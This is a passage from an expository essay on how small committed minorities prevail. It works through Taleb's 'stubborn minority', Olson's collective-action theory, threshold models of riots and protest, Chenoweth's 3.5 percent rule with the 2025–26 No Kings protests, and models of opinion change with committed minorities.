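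A minority can prevail this way without changing anyone's mind. The children at Evslin's school, for example, merely ate the fish. By contrast, in models of opinion change such as the one in *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics*, flexible people adopt the opinion of those around them.

The effect grows when small groups combine into larger ones. *When the stubborn minority wins*, weatherlinguist's blog post about the book, describes Taleb's picture of a square divided into four boxes, each divided into four again. One child who eats only kosher food leads the family to buy kosher, a few such families lead the local shop to do the same, and the shop's supplier follows.

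Suppose a share p of the population is inflexible, people form groups of four at random, and a group adopts the inflexible option if it has at least one inflexible member. A group stays flexible only if all four members are flexible, so the share of groups that adopt the option is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

If 5 percent of people are inflexible, 19 percent of the groups adopt the option. If these groups combine in fours by the same rule, 56 percent of the larger groups adopt it, and at the next level 96 percent do. A group at that level contains 64 people, and 96 percent is the chance that 64 people picked at random include at least one inflexible person.

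According to weatherlinguist, Taleb puts the necessary share at around three or four percent, and the system tips suddenly above it. The arithmetic of the nested groups has no such threshold. If only one person in a thousand is inflexible, six levels of groups are enough for 98 percent of the largest groups to adopt the minority's option. Any share above zero will do if there are enough levels. A minimum share appears only when people lose something by giving way, and it then depends on how much they lose.

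If a company sells a million bottles of a drink at a profit of 50 cents each, and 3 percent of its customers will buy only kosher drinks, losing them would cost it $15,000. Making every bottle kosher at an extra cost of one cent each would cost $10,000, so the company would do it. At two cents each, the change would cost $20,000, and the company would be better off without those customers. The minority gets its way only if its share of the customers is greater than the extra cost per bottle divided by the profit per bottle. It must therefore be more than 2 percent of customers if the change costs one cent per bottle, 4 percent if it costs two cents, and half if it costs 25 cents.

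Even when the change is cheap, the minority can't impose its choice if the company can easily supply both kinds. Suppose a separate kosher line costs $4,000 to set up, plus a cent for each of its 30,000 bottles. The total of $4,300 is well below the $10,000 for converting everything, so the other 97 percent keep the drink they had. Organic food looks more like this case. Taleb, who opposes genetically modified food, expects the minority that refuses it to win because the majority has no objection to the alternative. Evslin sees organic food taking up more shelf space, but he isn't convinced that he wants to pay more for it. As long as shops can stock both kinds and organic costs more, many customers will keep buying the cheaper one.

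The minority must also be spread out. Suppose a town of 6,400 people is divided into 100 groups of 64, and 320 people, or 5 percent, are inflexible. If they live all over town, about 96 of the groups contain at least one of them. If they all live in the same neighbourhood, they fill five groups, and the other 95 have no reason to change. The minority could start to sway others again if the groups were larger than the neighbourhood, but a supplier serving that many people is also more likely to be able to afford a separate line.

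The rule also works only if nobody else in the group insists on something that conflicts with the minority's demand. If one of four friends is vegetarian, the group will probably eat at a vegetarian restaurant. But if another insists on steak, they have to find a restaurant that serves both, or eat separately.

Taleb applies the idea to much bigger changes, where these conditions are harder to meet. Evslin quotes his account of how Egypt's Christians, the Copts, became a minority. Under Islamic law as Taleb describes it, a non-Muslim man who married a Muslim woman had to convert, any child with a Muslim parent was Muslim, and the penalty for leaving Islam was death. A small flow in one direction can add up. If 3 percent of each generation of Christians converted and nobody went back, 43 percent would be left after 28 generations, or about 700 years. But Taleb also says that many Copts converted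 to get a job or deal with a legal matter. And the Muslim minority could enforce the penalty for leaving only because it governed the country, whereas people who keep kosher have no such power over soft-drink companies.

The abolition of slavery, another of weatherlinguist's examples, fits even less well. The abolitionists were stubborn, but the slaveholders were not flexible. They stood to lose a great deal from abolition, and they fought it.

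## Why small groups organise more easily than large ones

Taleb's stubborn minority prevails because the others lose almost nothing by giving way. A majority can also lose a great deal in total if each member loses only a little. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) quotes the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who imagined a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives one person a thousand francs. That person will fight hard for it, the thousand will resist weakly, and the measure will probably pass.

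Mosca thought small groups had the advantage because they find it easier to agree. The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group of self-interested people will usually fail to act even if they all agree on what they want and how to get it.

### Ten firms and a million consumers

Suppose a tariff would bring ten firms $900,000 each and cost a million consumers $10 each. The firms would gain $9 million in total and the consumers would lose $10 million. A campaign costs $200,000, and if only one side campaigns, that side wins.

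Any one firm would come out $700,000 ahead if it paid for the whole campaign itself, while no consumer would spend $200,000 to save $10. If every consumer gave 20 cents, each would be $9.80 better off, but one person's 20 cents is very unlikely to decide the outcome. If the others pay, she saves $10 without contributing, and if they don't, her money is wasted. So she keeps it, and the others reason the same way. Because of this free riding, the tariff passes even though it takes more from consumers than it gives the firms.

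In Olson's notation, V is the total gain to the group, C is the cost, and F is one member's share of the gain. A member will pay the whole cost alone if

F > C/V

Each firm would get 10 percent of the firms' total gain, and the campaign would cost 2.2 percent of that gain. For the consumers, the campaign would cost 2 percent of their total savings, but each consumer would get only 0.0001 percent of those savings. If the $9 million were split equally among more firms, a single firm would still have a reason to pay for the whole campaign as long as there were fewer than 45 firms.

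Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain from paying the whole cost. Even a privileged group can fail if each member waits for another to pay. If the ten firms cannot talk to one another and are all equally likely to pay, each is indifferent between paying and waiting when the chance that none of the other nine pays is 2/9, the cost divided by the firm's gain. The chance that nobody pays is then 19 percent, compared with 5 percent if there were only two firms. Olson thought a group was unlikely to keep making this mistake.

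If the campaign cost $2 million, no firm would pay for it alone, but three firms could share it for $667,000 each. Each would know that the campaign would collapse if it pulled out, which is a reason to stay in, but each would also like a different firm to take its place. Olson calls such a group "intermediate" and concludes that it may or may not act. The consumers are a "latent" group, too large for anyone to notice whether any one member has contributed.

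Olson also expected small groups to do less than would be best for them. An extra dollar of campaigning benefits the ten firms together if it brings them more than a dollar in total, but a firm that gets a tenth of the gain will spend that dollar only if the total is more than ten. A group of unequal firms comes closer to spending the best amount. If one firm has half of the sales, it will keep spending until an extra dollar brings the group only two. The smaller firms then have no reason to add anything, so the largest firm pays for everything and gets half of the benefit. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested it could help explain why large countries seem to pay more than their share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations.

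A latent group can act if it offers what Olson calls a selective incentive, a reward that only contributors receive or a punishment that only non-contributors suffer. Compulsory union membership is one example. Suppose a consumers' association publishes a magazine and makes $5 a year on each subscription. With 40,000 subscribers, 4 percent of the consumers, it can pay for the campaign against the tariff, even if they all subscribed only for its washing machine reviews. Olson thought the power of large lobbying organisations was generally a by-product of services like this.

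His direct evidence that small groups act better is thin. He cites the sociologist John James, who found that in one large bank the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and the others averaged 14. But the bank's secretary told James that committees should be small "when you expect action" and large when you want opinions. So the bank may have made some committees small because they had work to do, in which case their size doesn't explain why they acted.

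### When larger groups do better

A larger group may do as much in total as a smaller one even if each member does less, because it has more members. Partly for this reason, the sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell write in *Paradox of Group Size* (1988) that Olson's claim about size "does not stand up to close technical analysis".

Esteban and Ray worked out when a larger group has the better chance. In their model, several groups compete for a decision, and a group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort that all groups make. Two quantities determine the effect of size:

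- **How much of the prize the members have to divide.** A legal right or a shorter working day is worth the same to each member however many there are, but a fixed sum of money is worth less to each as the group grows. Let u be the undivided part as a share of what one member would gain.
- **How steeply the cost of effort rises.** Let e be the percentage by which the cost of an extra unit of effort rises when a member's effort goes up by 1 percent. For someone who can borrow any amount at a fixed rate of interest, e is 0. If a person who gives up twice as many evenings finds the next one twice as hard to spare, e is 1.

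The larger of two groups is more likely to win if

u + e ≥ 1

with u measured in the smaller group. (If the prize is fully divided and e is exactly 1, the two have the same chance.) To see why, suppose that a group doubles in size and has to divide the whole prize, so each member has half as much at stake. If e is 1, each makes roughly half the effort, and the total stays the same. If e is 2, effort per member falls by only about 30 percent, because people cut the most burdensome hours first, and the total rises. If e is ½, effort per member falls to a quarter and the total halves. Only one combination guarantees Olson's result for groups of every size, which is a fully divided prize and a constant cost of effort.

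Applied to the tariff, the same equations give very different answers depending on e. If R is the firms' chance of winning divided by the consumers' chance, then

R^(1 + e) = 90,000 × (1/100,000)^e

where 90,000 is a firm's stake divided by a consumer's, and 1/100,000 is the number of firms divided by the number of consumers.

| e | Consumers' chance of defeating the tariff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 90,000 |
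| 0.5 | 2% |
| 1 | 51% |
| 2 | 98% |

This calculation assumes that firms and people face the same costs, which understates the consumers' disadvantage. A firm can hire more lobbyists at much the same price, whereas a person's time is limited. Esteban and Ray draw a similar contrast between rich and poor groups. They expect groups that fight with money, for example over tariffs, to be small and narrow, and groups that fight with their members' time, for example over welfare benefits, to be large.

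The consumers' good results also depend on the assumption that the first moment of effort is no burden. Someone with $10 at stake will then always do something, and a million tiny efforts add up. In reality, she must first find out that there is a tariff and what it costs her, which could easily use up $10 worth of her time. Olson's theory gives such initial burdens a large role, and he adds that the cost of organising grows with the number of people. Esteban and Ray's model seems the better guide when every small contribution counts and is easy to make, and Olson's when nothing happens until somebody has paid for an office and a staff.

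When members have to divide the whole prize among themselves, each member of a larger group can expect a lower payoff, even if the group wins more often. People who can choose their group may therefore prefer a small one.

*Group Size and Collective Action* compares 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that watch over their community forests together. The medium-sized villages monitored their forests much more successfully than the small or large ones. Very small villages might struggle if they have too few households to share a fixed cost, which would be consistent with Olson's account of initial costs. But 21 villages are a small sample, and even a large village is tiny compared with a million consumers.

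A group's success may also depend on how it organises. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey model the best possible organisation for a group in which each member alone knows how much they care. They show that a very simple voluntary scheme can achieve the same result when the group is large.

### Making members vote

People can free ride on voting too, since everyone on the winning side benefits whether or not they took the trouble to vote. A party can rarely pay its supporters to turn out, but their friends and neighbours can make it unpleasant to stay at home. Before the 2016 Iowa caucuses, for example, Ted Cruz's campaign sent likely supporters letters listing their own past voting record and those of their neighbours.

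*Voter Turnout with Peer Punishment* (Levine and Mattozzi, 2020) describes this example and analyses how such pressure affects large and small parties. In the model, each party sets a norm for which members should vote, excusing those for whom voting is too much trouble. It then punishes members who stay at home without a good excuse. Excuses are hard to check, so the party sometimes punishes people whom the norm excuses. That hurts the party, because they are its own members.

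Suppose a party of 40 and a party of 60 each want 30 votes, and the trouble of voting is spread evenly among each party's members, from nothing to the equivalent of losing $10. The smaller party has to persuade everyone whose trouble is equivalent to $7.50 or less, so it must threaten a punishment at least as bad as losing $7.50. The larger party needs only the members whose trouble is equivalent to $5 or less. If neither party can tell a good excuse from a bad one, each has to punish everyone who stays at home.

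| | Party of 40 | Party of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Members who stay at home | 10 | 30 |
| Total cost of voting | $112.50 | $75 |
| Total cost of punishment | 10 × $7.50 = $75 | 30 × $5 = $150 |
| Total if excuses are easy to check | $112.50 | $75 |
| Total if excuses are impossible to check | $187.50 | $225 |

If excuses are easy to check, nobody is punished undeservedly, and the larger party gets its 30 votes with less burden on its members because it can draw on the keenest of them. If excuses are impossible to check, the smaller party gets its votes with less burden because it has fewer people to punish. In this example, the burden is the same for both parties when a member with a genuine excuse is half as likely to be punished as one without.

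The size of the stakes also matters. Suppose that excuses are impossible to check and that victory is worth the same total amount to either party, such as a budget that the winners divide. If that amount is $250, the smaller party would be willing to turn out all 40 of its members, and the larger party no more than 35 of its 60 members. At $300, the larger party would be willing to turn out all 60. A modest rise in the stakes shifts the advantage to the larger party because the closer it gets to full turnout, the fewer people it has left to punish. The party with the advantage doesn't always win, however, because both parties vary their efforts unpredictably in the model.

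Levine and Mattozzi prove that the smaller party has the advantage if excuses are hard enough to check, the party is not too small, and the stakes are neither very low nor very high. When the stakes are very low, the larger party has the advantage because only people who always vote turn out, and it has more of them. The larger party also has the advantage if victory is worth the same to each member of either party, as a civil right might be, however hard excuses are to check. A minority is therefore more likely to win a vote about money than one about rights.

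The model implies that making voting easier can lower turnout. Neighbours can see who votes at a polling station, but not who posts a ballot. Levine and Mattozzi cite Patricia Funk's study of postal voting in Switzerland as evidence of this effect. They also cite a British experiment in 2000 in which putting polling booths in shops failed to raise turnout.

The evidence that social pressure brings people to the polls is much stronger than the evidence that it helps the smaller side. Levine and Mattozzi themselves cite a laboratory experiment by Thomas Palfrey and Kirill Pogorelskiy, *Communication among Voters Benefits the Majority Party*, in which communication within parties raised turnout. Levine and Mattozzi's model also assumes that people lose nothing by punishing others, so it doesn't explain why anyone takes the trouble to do it.

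### Elections that few people notice

Levine and Mattozzi's main example of a small party with an advantage is the teachers' union in an American school board election. Many districts hold these elections on a different day from state and national ones. In 2000, such elections in Michigan drew an average of 7.8 percent of registered voters, compared with about 65 percent in a typical presidential election, according to The Journalist's Resource.

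Anzia (2011) argues in *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups* that holding elections on separate dates helps organised groups. People with a large stake vote whatever the date, so they make up more of a smaller total, and each extra supporter the group brings to the polls counts for more. In Minnesota, median turnout was 13 percent of registered voters in separate school elections in 2007, and 23 points higher in those held with the 2006 state and congressional elections. Suppose teachers and their allies cast votes equal to 4 percent of registered voters in either case. They would cast 31 percent of the votes in the separate election and win even if the other voters opposed them by 72 to 28. In the combined election they would cast 11 percent and lose if the others opposed them by more than 56 to 44.

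To find out whether this affects policy, Anzia compared teachers' pay in 672 districts in eight states where only some districts hold separate elections. The comparison controlled for state and for district characteristics including size, income and ethnic make-up. Districts with separate elections paid new teachers 1.5 percent more, teachers with a master's degree and ten years' experience 3.8 percent more, and those at the top of the pay scale 4.2 percent more. This pattern fits other research showing that unions respond more to senior teachers than to new ones.

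Voters who turn out for separate elections might simply want to spend more on schools. If so, superintendents, who run the districts, should also earn more where elections are separate, but Anzia found no such difference in Minnesota. Or strong unions might obtain both separate elections and high pay. The results barely changed when Anzia accounted for how many teachers belonged to the largest union, although she admits this is a crude measure of its strength.

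The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from districts that changed their election dates. Until 1986, all school districts in California held their elections in odd years. A new law then let them move to even years, when voters also choose a president or governor, and about two thirds had moved by 2008. Berry and Gersen (2011), in *Election Timing and Public Policy*, compared teacher pay in the districts that moved with pay in those that kept odd years. The figures are for a typical teacher, in 2008 dollars.

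| | 1987, before any district could move | Average, 1999–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Districts that moved to even years | $60,517 | $60,845 |
| Districts that stayed with odd years | $62,516 | $63,433 |
| Difference | $1,999 | $2,588 |

The later gap of about 4 percent is close to Anzia's estimate, but about three quarters of it existed while every district still voted in odd years. The change of date can account for at most the remaining $589, just under 1 percent of pay, and Berry and Gersen found that even this was not statistically robust. Yet median turnout was 33 percent in even years and 13 percent in odd ones. Comparing districts before and after the change is a more convincing test than comparing different districts at one time, though California is unusual because the state largely determines how much money each district has.

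California districts also chose whether to move their elections, whereas a 2006 Texas law forced about a fifth of the state's school districts to hold theirs on the same day as national ones. Anzia's later study, *The Election Timing Effect*, found that these Texas districts then gave teachers significantly smaller raises. Together, the results suggest that low turnout helps an organised minority, but by a few percent of pay at most. By comparison, a California district at the 75th percentile of teacher pay paid about 20 percent more than one at the 25th.

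Berry and Gersen suggest that a union that can dominate an election gains so little from it partly because people who usually stay at home may vote if the board favours the union too openly. The political scientist David Truman had made much the same argument about interest groups in general, saying that they moderate their demands because they fear that the people they harm will organise too. This was part of pluralism, the leading theory in American political science after the war. The journalist Jonathan Rauch, quoted in Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013), wrote that Olson's book "blew a hole in the hull" of pluralism.

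Olson objected that Truman's argument is hard to test, because whenever a group fails to organise, a pluralist can say that the harm wasn't serious. He also objected that it doesn't explain why any one member of a large group would bother to act, even if the harm is serious. This second objection is weaker in a school election than in a lobbying campaign. An angry parent can vote without any organisation if she has an hour free and knows the date of the election, and when it coincides with a presidential election, she can vote in both on the same trip.

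## How many must start before others join

A parent can vote in a school election whether or not anyone else does, but a worker thinking about a strike has to consider how many others will walk out, because an employer can easily dismiss ten strikers but not a thousand. Many people therefore wait until enough others are taking part, so a small group that goes first can bring in a much larger one. How small that group can be depends on how many participants each of the others needs to see before joining.

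### Granovetter's crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the second person to join, and the two of them are enough for the third. In the end all 100 riot.

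If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe the original crowd as radicals and the changed one as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

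He found the same sensitivity when thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If they are all close to 25, hardly anyone is ready to start. As the spread widens, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes about 12.2. At that point only about two of the 100 people would riot alone. Two people can therefore bring in nearly everyone in one crowd but only about four others in a crowd with almost the same thresholds. With a still wider spread, the number falls back towards 50, because more people have thresholds too high for any crowd to reach.

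Chance also matters. Suppose each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common in a city, and crowds of 100 gather at random. A crowd has a 37 percent chance of containing nobody who will start a riot, and a 14 percent chance of containing one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. About half of all crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, so two cities with identical populations can have very different histories of rioting.

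Friendships also affect how many people join. Granovetter considers someone who will join once half the crowd has, and who counts each friend as two strangers. If 48 of 100 people are rioting, including 15 of this person's 20 friends, the weighted count is 63 out of 120, and the person joins. But friendships can also stop a riot that depends on each person joining in turn. When Granovetter's team simulated friendships in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result was a single rioter.

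Thresholds are hard to measure before people act. If a researcher infers them from the order in which people joined, the model explains that order by definition. David Dozier tried to avoid this by using records of the month in which each woman in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. He estimated how thresholds varied with women's characteristics in 18 villages, then predicted the outcome in the other five. His predictions were far better than those of ordinary methods when the characteristics accounted for more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they accounted for less. Granovetter warns, however, that adopting family planning may have caused some of the characteristics.

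Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, describes threshold models as one of the main influences on the debate about the Arab Spring. These models explain how a revolution can surprise everyone. But if two nearly identical crowds can behave in opposite ways, a threshold model can fit a revolution or the lack of one equally well after the event.

### Schelling's diagram

Granovetter took the idea of thresholds from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had used it to explain how neighbourhoods become segregated. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling also applied his model to attendance at faculty seminars, volleyball games, jaywalking and applause. His diagram plots how many people will turn up against how many they expect to turn up, and a diagonal line marks where the two numbers are equal.

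Suppose some of the hundred club members hold a weekly meeting about the clubhouse, and that everyone expects last week's attendance to repeat itself.

| Members expected | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members who come | 4 | 6 | 11 | 22 | 40 | 59 | 72 | 80 | 84 | 86 | 88 |

The curve crosses the diagonal at about 5, at 40 and at about 85. If 45 members come one week, about 50 come the next, then 58, 69 and 80, and attendance settles at 85. If 35 come, attendance drops to 31, 24, 15 and 9, and settles at 5. The critical mass for self-sustaining attendance is therefore 40. The members want the same things in both cases, so a meeting of 5 is poor evidence that few of them care.

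The organisers could get past 40 by offering everyone a free dinner once. Alternatively, ten of the 12 members who would never normally come could decide to attend every week. With the four who always come, that makes 14. Attendance would climb slowly past 20, then faster, and pass 40 without a free dinner. With only nine recruits, it would stop at 20. A movement can therefore need far fewer committed people than its critical mass, if each small rise in attendance brings in a few more.

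### Who pays for the start

Schelling and Granovetter do not explain why people have the thresholds they do. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell, with Ruy Teixeira, gave one answer in *A Theory of the Critical Mass* (1985), which examines how much each contribution adds to what earlier ones have achieved.

Suppose 100 households want the council to reopen a library, and an evening of campaigning costs a household the equivalent of $10. If the council ignores small campaigns, the first few evenings achieve little. Say the first evening is worth 20 cents to each household, the second 40 cents, the third 60 cents, and so on. No household gains by giving the first evening. But once 50 evenings have been given, each further one is worth more than $10 to the household that gives it, so every household wants to join in.

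Five keen households with ten evenings each to spare can therefore start a campaign that the other 95 will finish, but each must trust the other four to do their share. A household that gives its ten evenings alone gives up time worth $100 and gains $11. If the other four have already given theirs, the fifth household gains $91 directly from its own evenings, which also bring in everyone else.

Now suppose early contributions achieve the most, perhaps because the council only needs a reminder. The first evening is worth $20 to each household, the second $19, the third $18, and so on. Many households would give the first evening. Once ten have given one each, an eleventh is worth only $10 to whoever gives it, so the campaign stops. The other 90 households do nothing, although one more evening would be worth $1,000 to the 100 households together.

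The order in which people contribute matters here. Suppose each household can give one evening, and ten households care twice as much as the rest. If those ten go first, the others have no reason to add anything. If ten of the others go first, the keen households still gain by adding five more evenings. Keen households therefore have a reason to wait and to hide how much they care.

In their later article on group size, Oliver and Marwell argued that a larger group can be easier to mobilise if the cost of success doesn't rise with the number who benefit. Suppose a campaign for a law costs $100,000, and one person in a thousand would give $5,000 while the rest give nothing. A town of 10,000 has ten such donors, who can raise half the money. A city of 100,000 has 100, and any 20 of them, or 0.02 percent of the city, can raise it all.

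A very large group may even need fewer contributors than a small one. If one person in 100,000 would pay the whole $100,000, a country of ten million probably has about a hundred such people and needs only one. Size helps this way only if members differ widely in wealth or interest. Olson's argument is strongest when members are similar, as with the million consumers who each lose the same $10 to a tariff. The willing few must also be able to find one another, which is easier if they already know each other. Oliver and Marwell drew their conclusions from mathematics and simulations, and in a real group people usually don't know how interest and money are distributed until somebody asks for contributions.

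### Majorities that don't know they are majorities

The club members in Schelling's diagram wait for others to act, but they may know what the others want. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), an article on the East European revolutions of 1989, the economist Timur Kuran argued that people under a repressive government often don't know what others want, because many praise the government in public but dislike it in private. Kuran calls this preference falsification. A person's threshold for protesting falls as their private dislike grows, because pretending becomes harder to bear.

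He illustrates this with a society of ten people, whose thresholds as percentages of the population are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. One person protests, and nobody joins, because the next two need to see 20 percent of the population protesting. Then something, perhaps a humiliating visit to a government office, lowers the second person's threshold to 10. That person joins, which meets the third person's threshold of 20, and protest spreads until nine of the ten have joined.

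The day before, all nine people appeared to support the government. All nine may have opposed it, but each had reason to think, from the others' silence, that hardly anyone agreed. Granovetter mentions a similar case, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "pluralistic ignorance". Some women in a village may use contraception secretly, so others who would use it if they knew how many already do never find out. He also cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't particularly want to commit crimes but couldn't say so without losing face. A group can do what most of its members dislike even when no minority insists on it.

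Kuran cites a survey in which 76 percent of East Germans said the revolution of 1989 had totally surprised them, and only 5 percent said they had expected it. His theory predicts this surprise, but other explanations also fit. The Soviet Union had made clear that it would no longer send troops to save its allies, which lowered the risk of protesting for everybody at once.

The size of the final crowd also doesn't reveal what people think. Someone with a threshold of 80 may have liked the old government and joined the protest because it had become dangerous not to. A protest joined by nine in ten people can therefore exaggerate opposition, just as silence under a repressive government can hide it. A secret ballot is better evidence of people's views than silence or the size of a crowd.

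### The 3.5 percent rule

The best-known estimate of how many people a movement needs comes from the Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth. In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth said that no campaign between 1900 and 2006 had failed after gaining the "active and sustained participation" of 3.5 percent of the population, a phrase quoted in *Civil resistance and the 3.5% rule*. That figure is far below the 25 percent that some experiments have found necessary to overturn a convention, but those experiments measure how many people it takes to convert the rest of a group, not to force a government to yield.

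The data come from 323 campaigns that Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), they included only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants that aimed to overthrow a regime, not reform it. A campaign counted as a success only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak and without material aid from abroad. These criteria excluded the US civil rights movement and made India's independence struggle only a partial success. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the armed ones.

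According to Commons Library, an online collection for activists, participation was the number of people at a campaign's largest single event, usually a mass demonstration. If a different 1 percent of the population marched on each of four Sundays, the campaign's figure would be 1 percent. The measure therefore doesn't show whether participation was "sustained".

The 3.5 percent threshold was set above the largest failed campaign in the data, not at a natural boundary, so one failure above it can move it. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2020) reports that the uprising in Bahrain of 2011 to 2014 failed with more than 6 percent of the population taking part. By the original method, the threshold would now have to be above 6 percent. Brunei is a second exception. Chenoweth calls the figure a rule of thumb and adds that most successful nonviolent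 movements never reached 3.5 percent, so it is neither a minimum nor a guarantee.

Few campaigns ever become so large, which is another reason for caution. By the usual statistical standard, even 20 successes without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 14 percent.

The dataset may also be missing failures, because peaceful campaigns that come to nothing attract little attention. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, re-ran the eight regressions behind the claim that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. In three of them, the difference was not statistically significant. In the fullest of the others, which used 134 campaigns, adding a single overlooked nonviolent failure was usually enough to make the difference insignificant. The study doesn't test the 3.5 percent rule, and historians are much less likely to overlook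 a march by 3.5 percent of a country than a small failed one, so missing failures probably distort comparisons among smaller campaigns more than they distort the rule.

The same regression's coefficients imply that doubling the number of participants raises the odds of success by about 30 percent, while doubling the country's population lowers them by about 27 percent. The effect of size therefore depends roughly on the share of the population taking part. But the regression assumes a smooth relationship, so it cannot show whether the odds change abruptly at 3.5 percent.

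### Does the crowd bring down the government?

Even if every campaign with a large crowd had succeeded, that would not prove that large crowds cause governments to fall. If people's thresholds for joining depend on danger, more people will protest once a government looks too weak to punish them. The government's weakness would then produce both the crowd and the success. To measure the effect of crowd size, researchers would need crowds that grew for reasons unrelated to the government's strength, and peak turnout figures don't identify those crowds.

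Crowds could plausibly have an effect of their own, though. When protesters converged on Belgrade in 2000 to force out Slobodan Milošević, police ignored an order to fire. Some said afterwards that they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. Police or soldiers are more likely to see someone they know in a larger crowd, and much less likely to when they come from another country, as the Saudi troops sent to Bahrain did.

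Governments seem to have learned from such cases. According to Harvard Magazine, 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 percent have since 2010. Chenoweth attributes the fall partly to fewer defections by security forces and partly to movements that rely on street protests without strikes or boycotts. In more recent work with Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking, Chenoweth found that movements that target a regime's wavering supporters can set off a cascade of defections with very few participants, so who defects may matter more than how many people protest.

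A movement that gets 3.5 percent of the population to take part is also rarely a small minority in opinion. Harvard Kennedy School summarises Chenoweth's view that when so many people are active, a high proportion of the population probably sympathises. The arithmetic supports this, since a movement backed by 60 percent of the population needs only one supporter in 17 to turn out, while a movement backed by 10 percent needs more than one in three. In the first case, the marchers are a few people taking risks on behalf of a majority, not a minority imposing its will. But we can't tell which kind of movement it is from the size of the crowd, and Chenoweth says only comprehensive opinion polling could measure the wider support.

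### No Kings

American activists adopted 3.5 percent of the population as a target after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. That is nearly 12 million people protesting on one day. The largest attempts to reach it were the four nationwide "No Kings" protests against his administration.

| Date | Estimated turnout | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| June 14, 2025 | 4–6 million (data journalists) | 1.2–1.8% |
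| October 18, 2025 | 5–6 million (data journalist), 7 million (organisers) | 1.5–2.0% |
| March 28, 2026 | over 8 million (organisers) | 2.3% |
| October 17, 2026 | 9 million (press report) | 2.6% |

The trend is less certain than the table suggests. A column in Deseret News (2025) reports that the data journalist G. Elliott Morris thought 7 million a bit optimistic for the October 2025 rallies and later settled on 5 to 6 million. It also points out that the rallies missed the activists' own target. *Fourth Nationwide No Kings Day of Action Focused on Voter Mobilization* (2026), in the San Francisco Bay Times, gives the figure of 9 million and calls that day the largest so far. But the New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *'No Kings' Rallies Turn Focus to Voting* (2026), found the rallies "more subdued and in many cases smaller" than earlier ones.

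Even specialists have difficulty counting protesters. Chenoweth and three colleagues (2025) note in *The resistance reaches into Trump country* that their database contains only reported events and that many records lack a verified crowd size. They also found protests in a wider range of counties than at any time since January 2017, including many that had voted for Trump. In Kingsport, Tennessee, nearly 10 percent of the city's population turned out in June 2025, but the rule concerns whole countries.

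Since no count reached 3.5 percent, these protests neither confirm nor refute the rule. Even a protest that reached that share might not be a fair test, because the campaigns in the dataset sought to overthrow governments or win territory, and their organisers had never heard of the rule. Chenoweth has warned that nobody knows whether it will hold once people deliberately aim for the number. A movement can draw a crowd that large for a day without building the organisation that earlier movements needed to do so.

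The fourth protest focused on getting people to vote in the midterm elections, where a movement must outvote its opponents in enough districts. The Republicans lost their House majority in November, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so the result is weak evidence that the rallies worked.

*Protest in Trump's America* (Fisher 2026) describes a spring 2026 survey of over 23,000 Americans, in which 16 percent said they had taken part in a protest. This is several times the turnout on any single day, so it isn't comparable to the 3.5 percent figure. Another 28 percent said they wanted to take part. Some of them may be waiting for bigger crowds, as in Granovetter's model, while others may have been working on the day of a protest. A bigger crowd would bring out only the first group.

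## Committed minorities in models of opinion change

A worker who joins a strike once enough others are out may have wanted one all along. Physicists have studied how people change their minds, using models in which everyone takes on the opinions of those they talk to, except for a committed minority who never change theirs. Suppose 30 members of a club are committed to selling the clubhouse, while each of the other 70 goes along with whatever most people in a conversation think. In such models the 30, and sometimes far fewer, convert the rest without threats, rewards or better arguments.

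### Conversations in threes

Galam, who also modelled the layers of voting described earlier, worked out a simple case with the theoretical biologist Frans Jacobs in *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics*. In each round, everyone joins a new random group of three, and all three adopt the majority opinion in their group.

Let p be the share of people who hold opinion A, while the rest hold B. A group of three has an A majority if all its members hold A, with probability p³, or if exactly two do, with probability 3p²(1 − p). A's share in the next round is the sum of these probabilities, 3p² − 2p³. The opinion that is ahead therefore grows, as the larger party does from level to level in Galam's hierarchy.

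Now suppose that a share x of the whole population is committed to A and nobody is committed to B. This makes a difference only where one A supporter meets two B supporters. An ordinary person would switch to B, but a committed one doesn't. The chance that a randomly chosen person is committed and meets two B supporters is x(1 − p)². Adding this to A's share and multiplying out gives

p → −2p³ + (3 + x)p² − 2xp + x

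Support stays the same from one round to the next at p = 1, where everyone holds A, and at

p = ¼ [1 + x ± √(1 − 6x + x²)]

The lower of these two values is stable, so A's support returns to it after a small disturbance. If A's support exceeds the higher value, A goes on to convert everyone; otherwise, its support falls back to the lower value.

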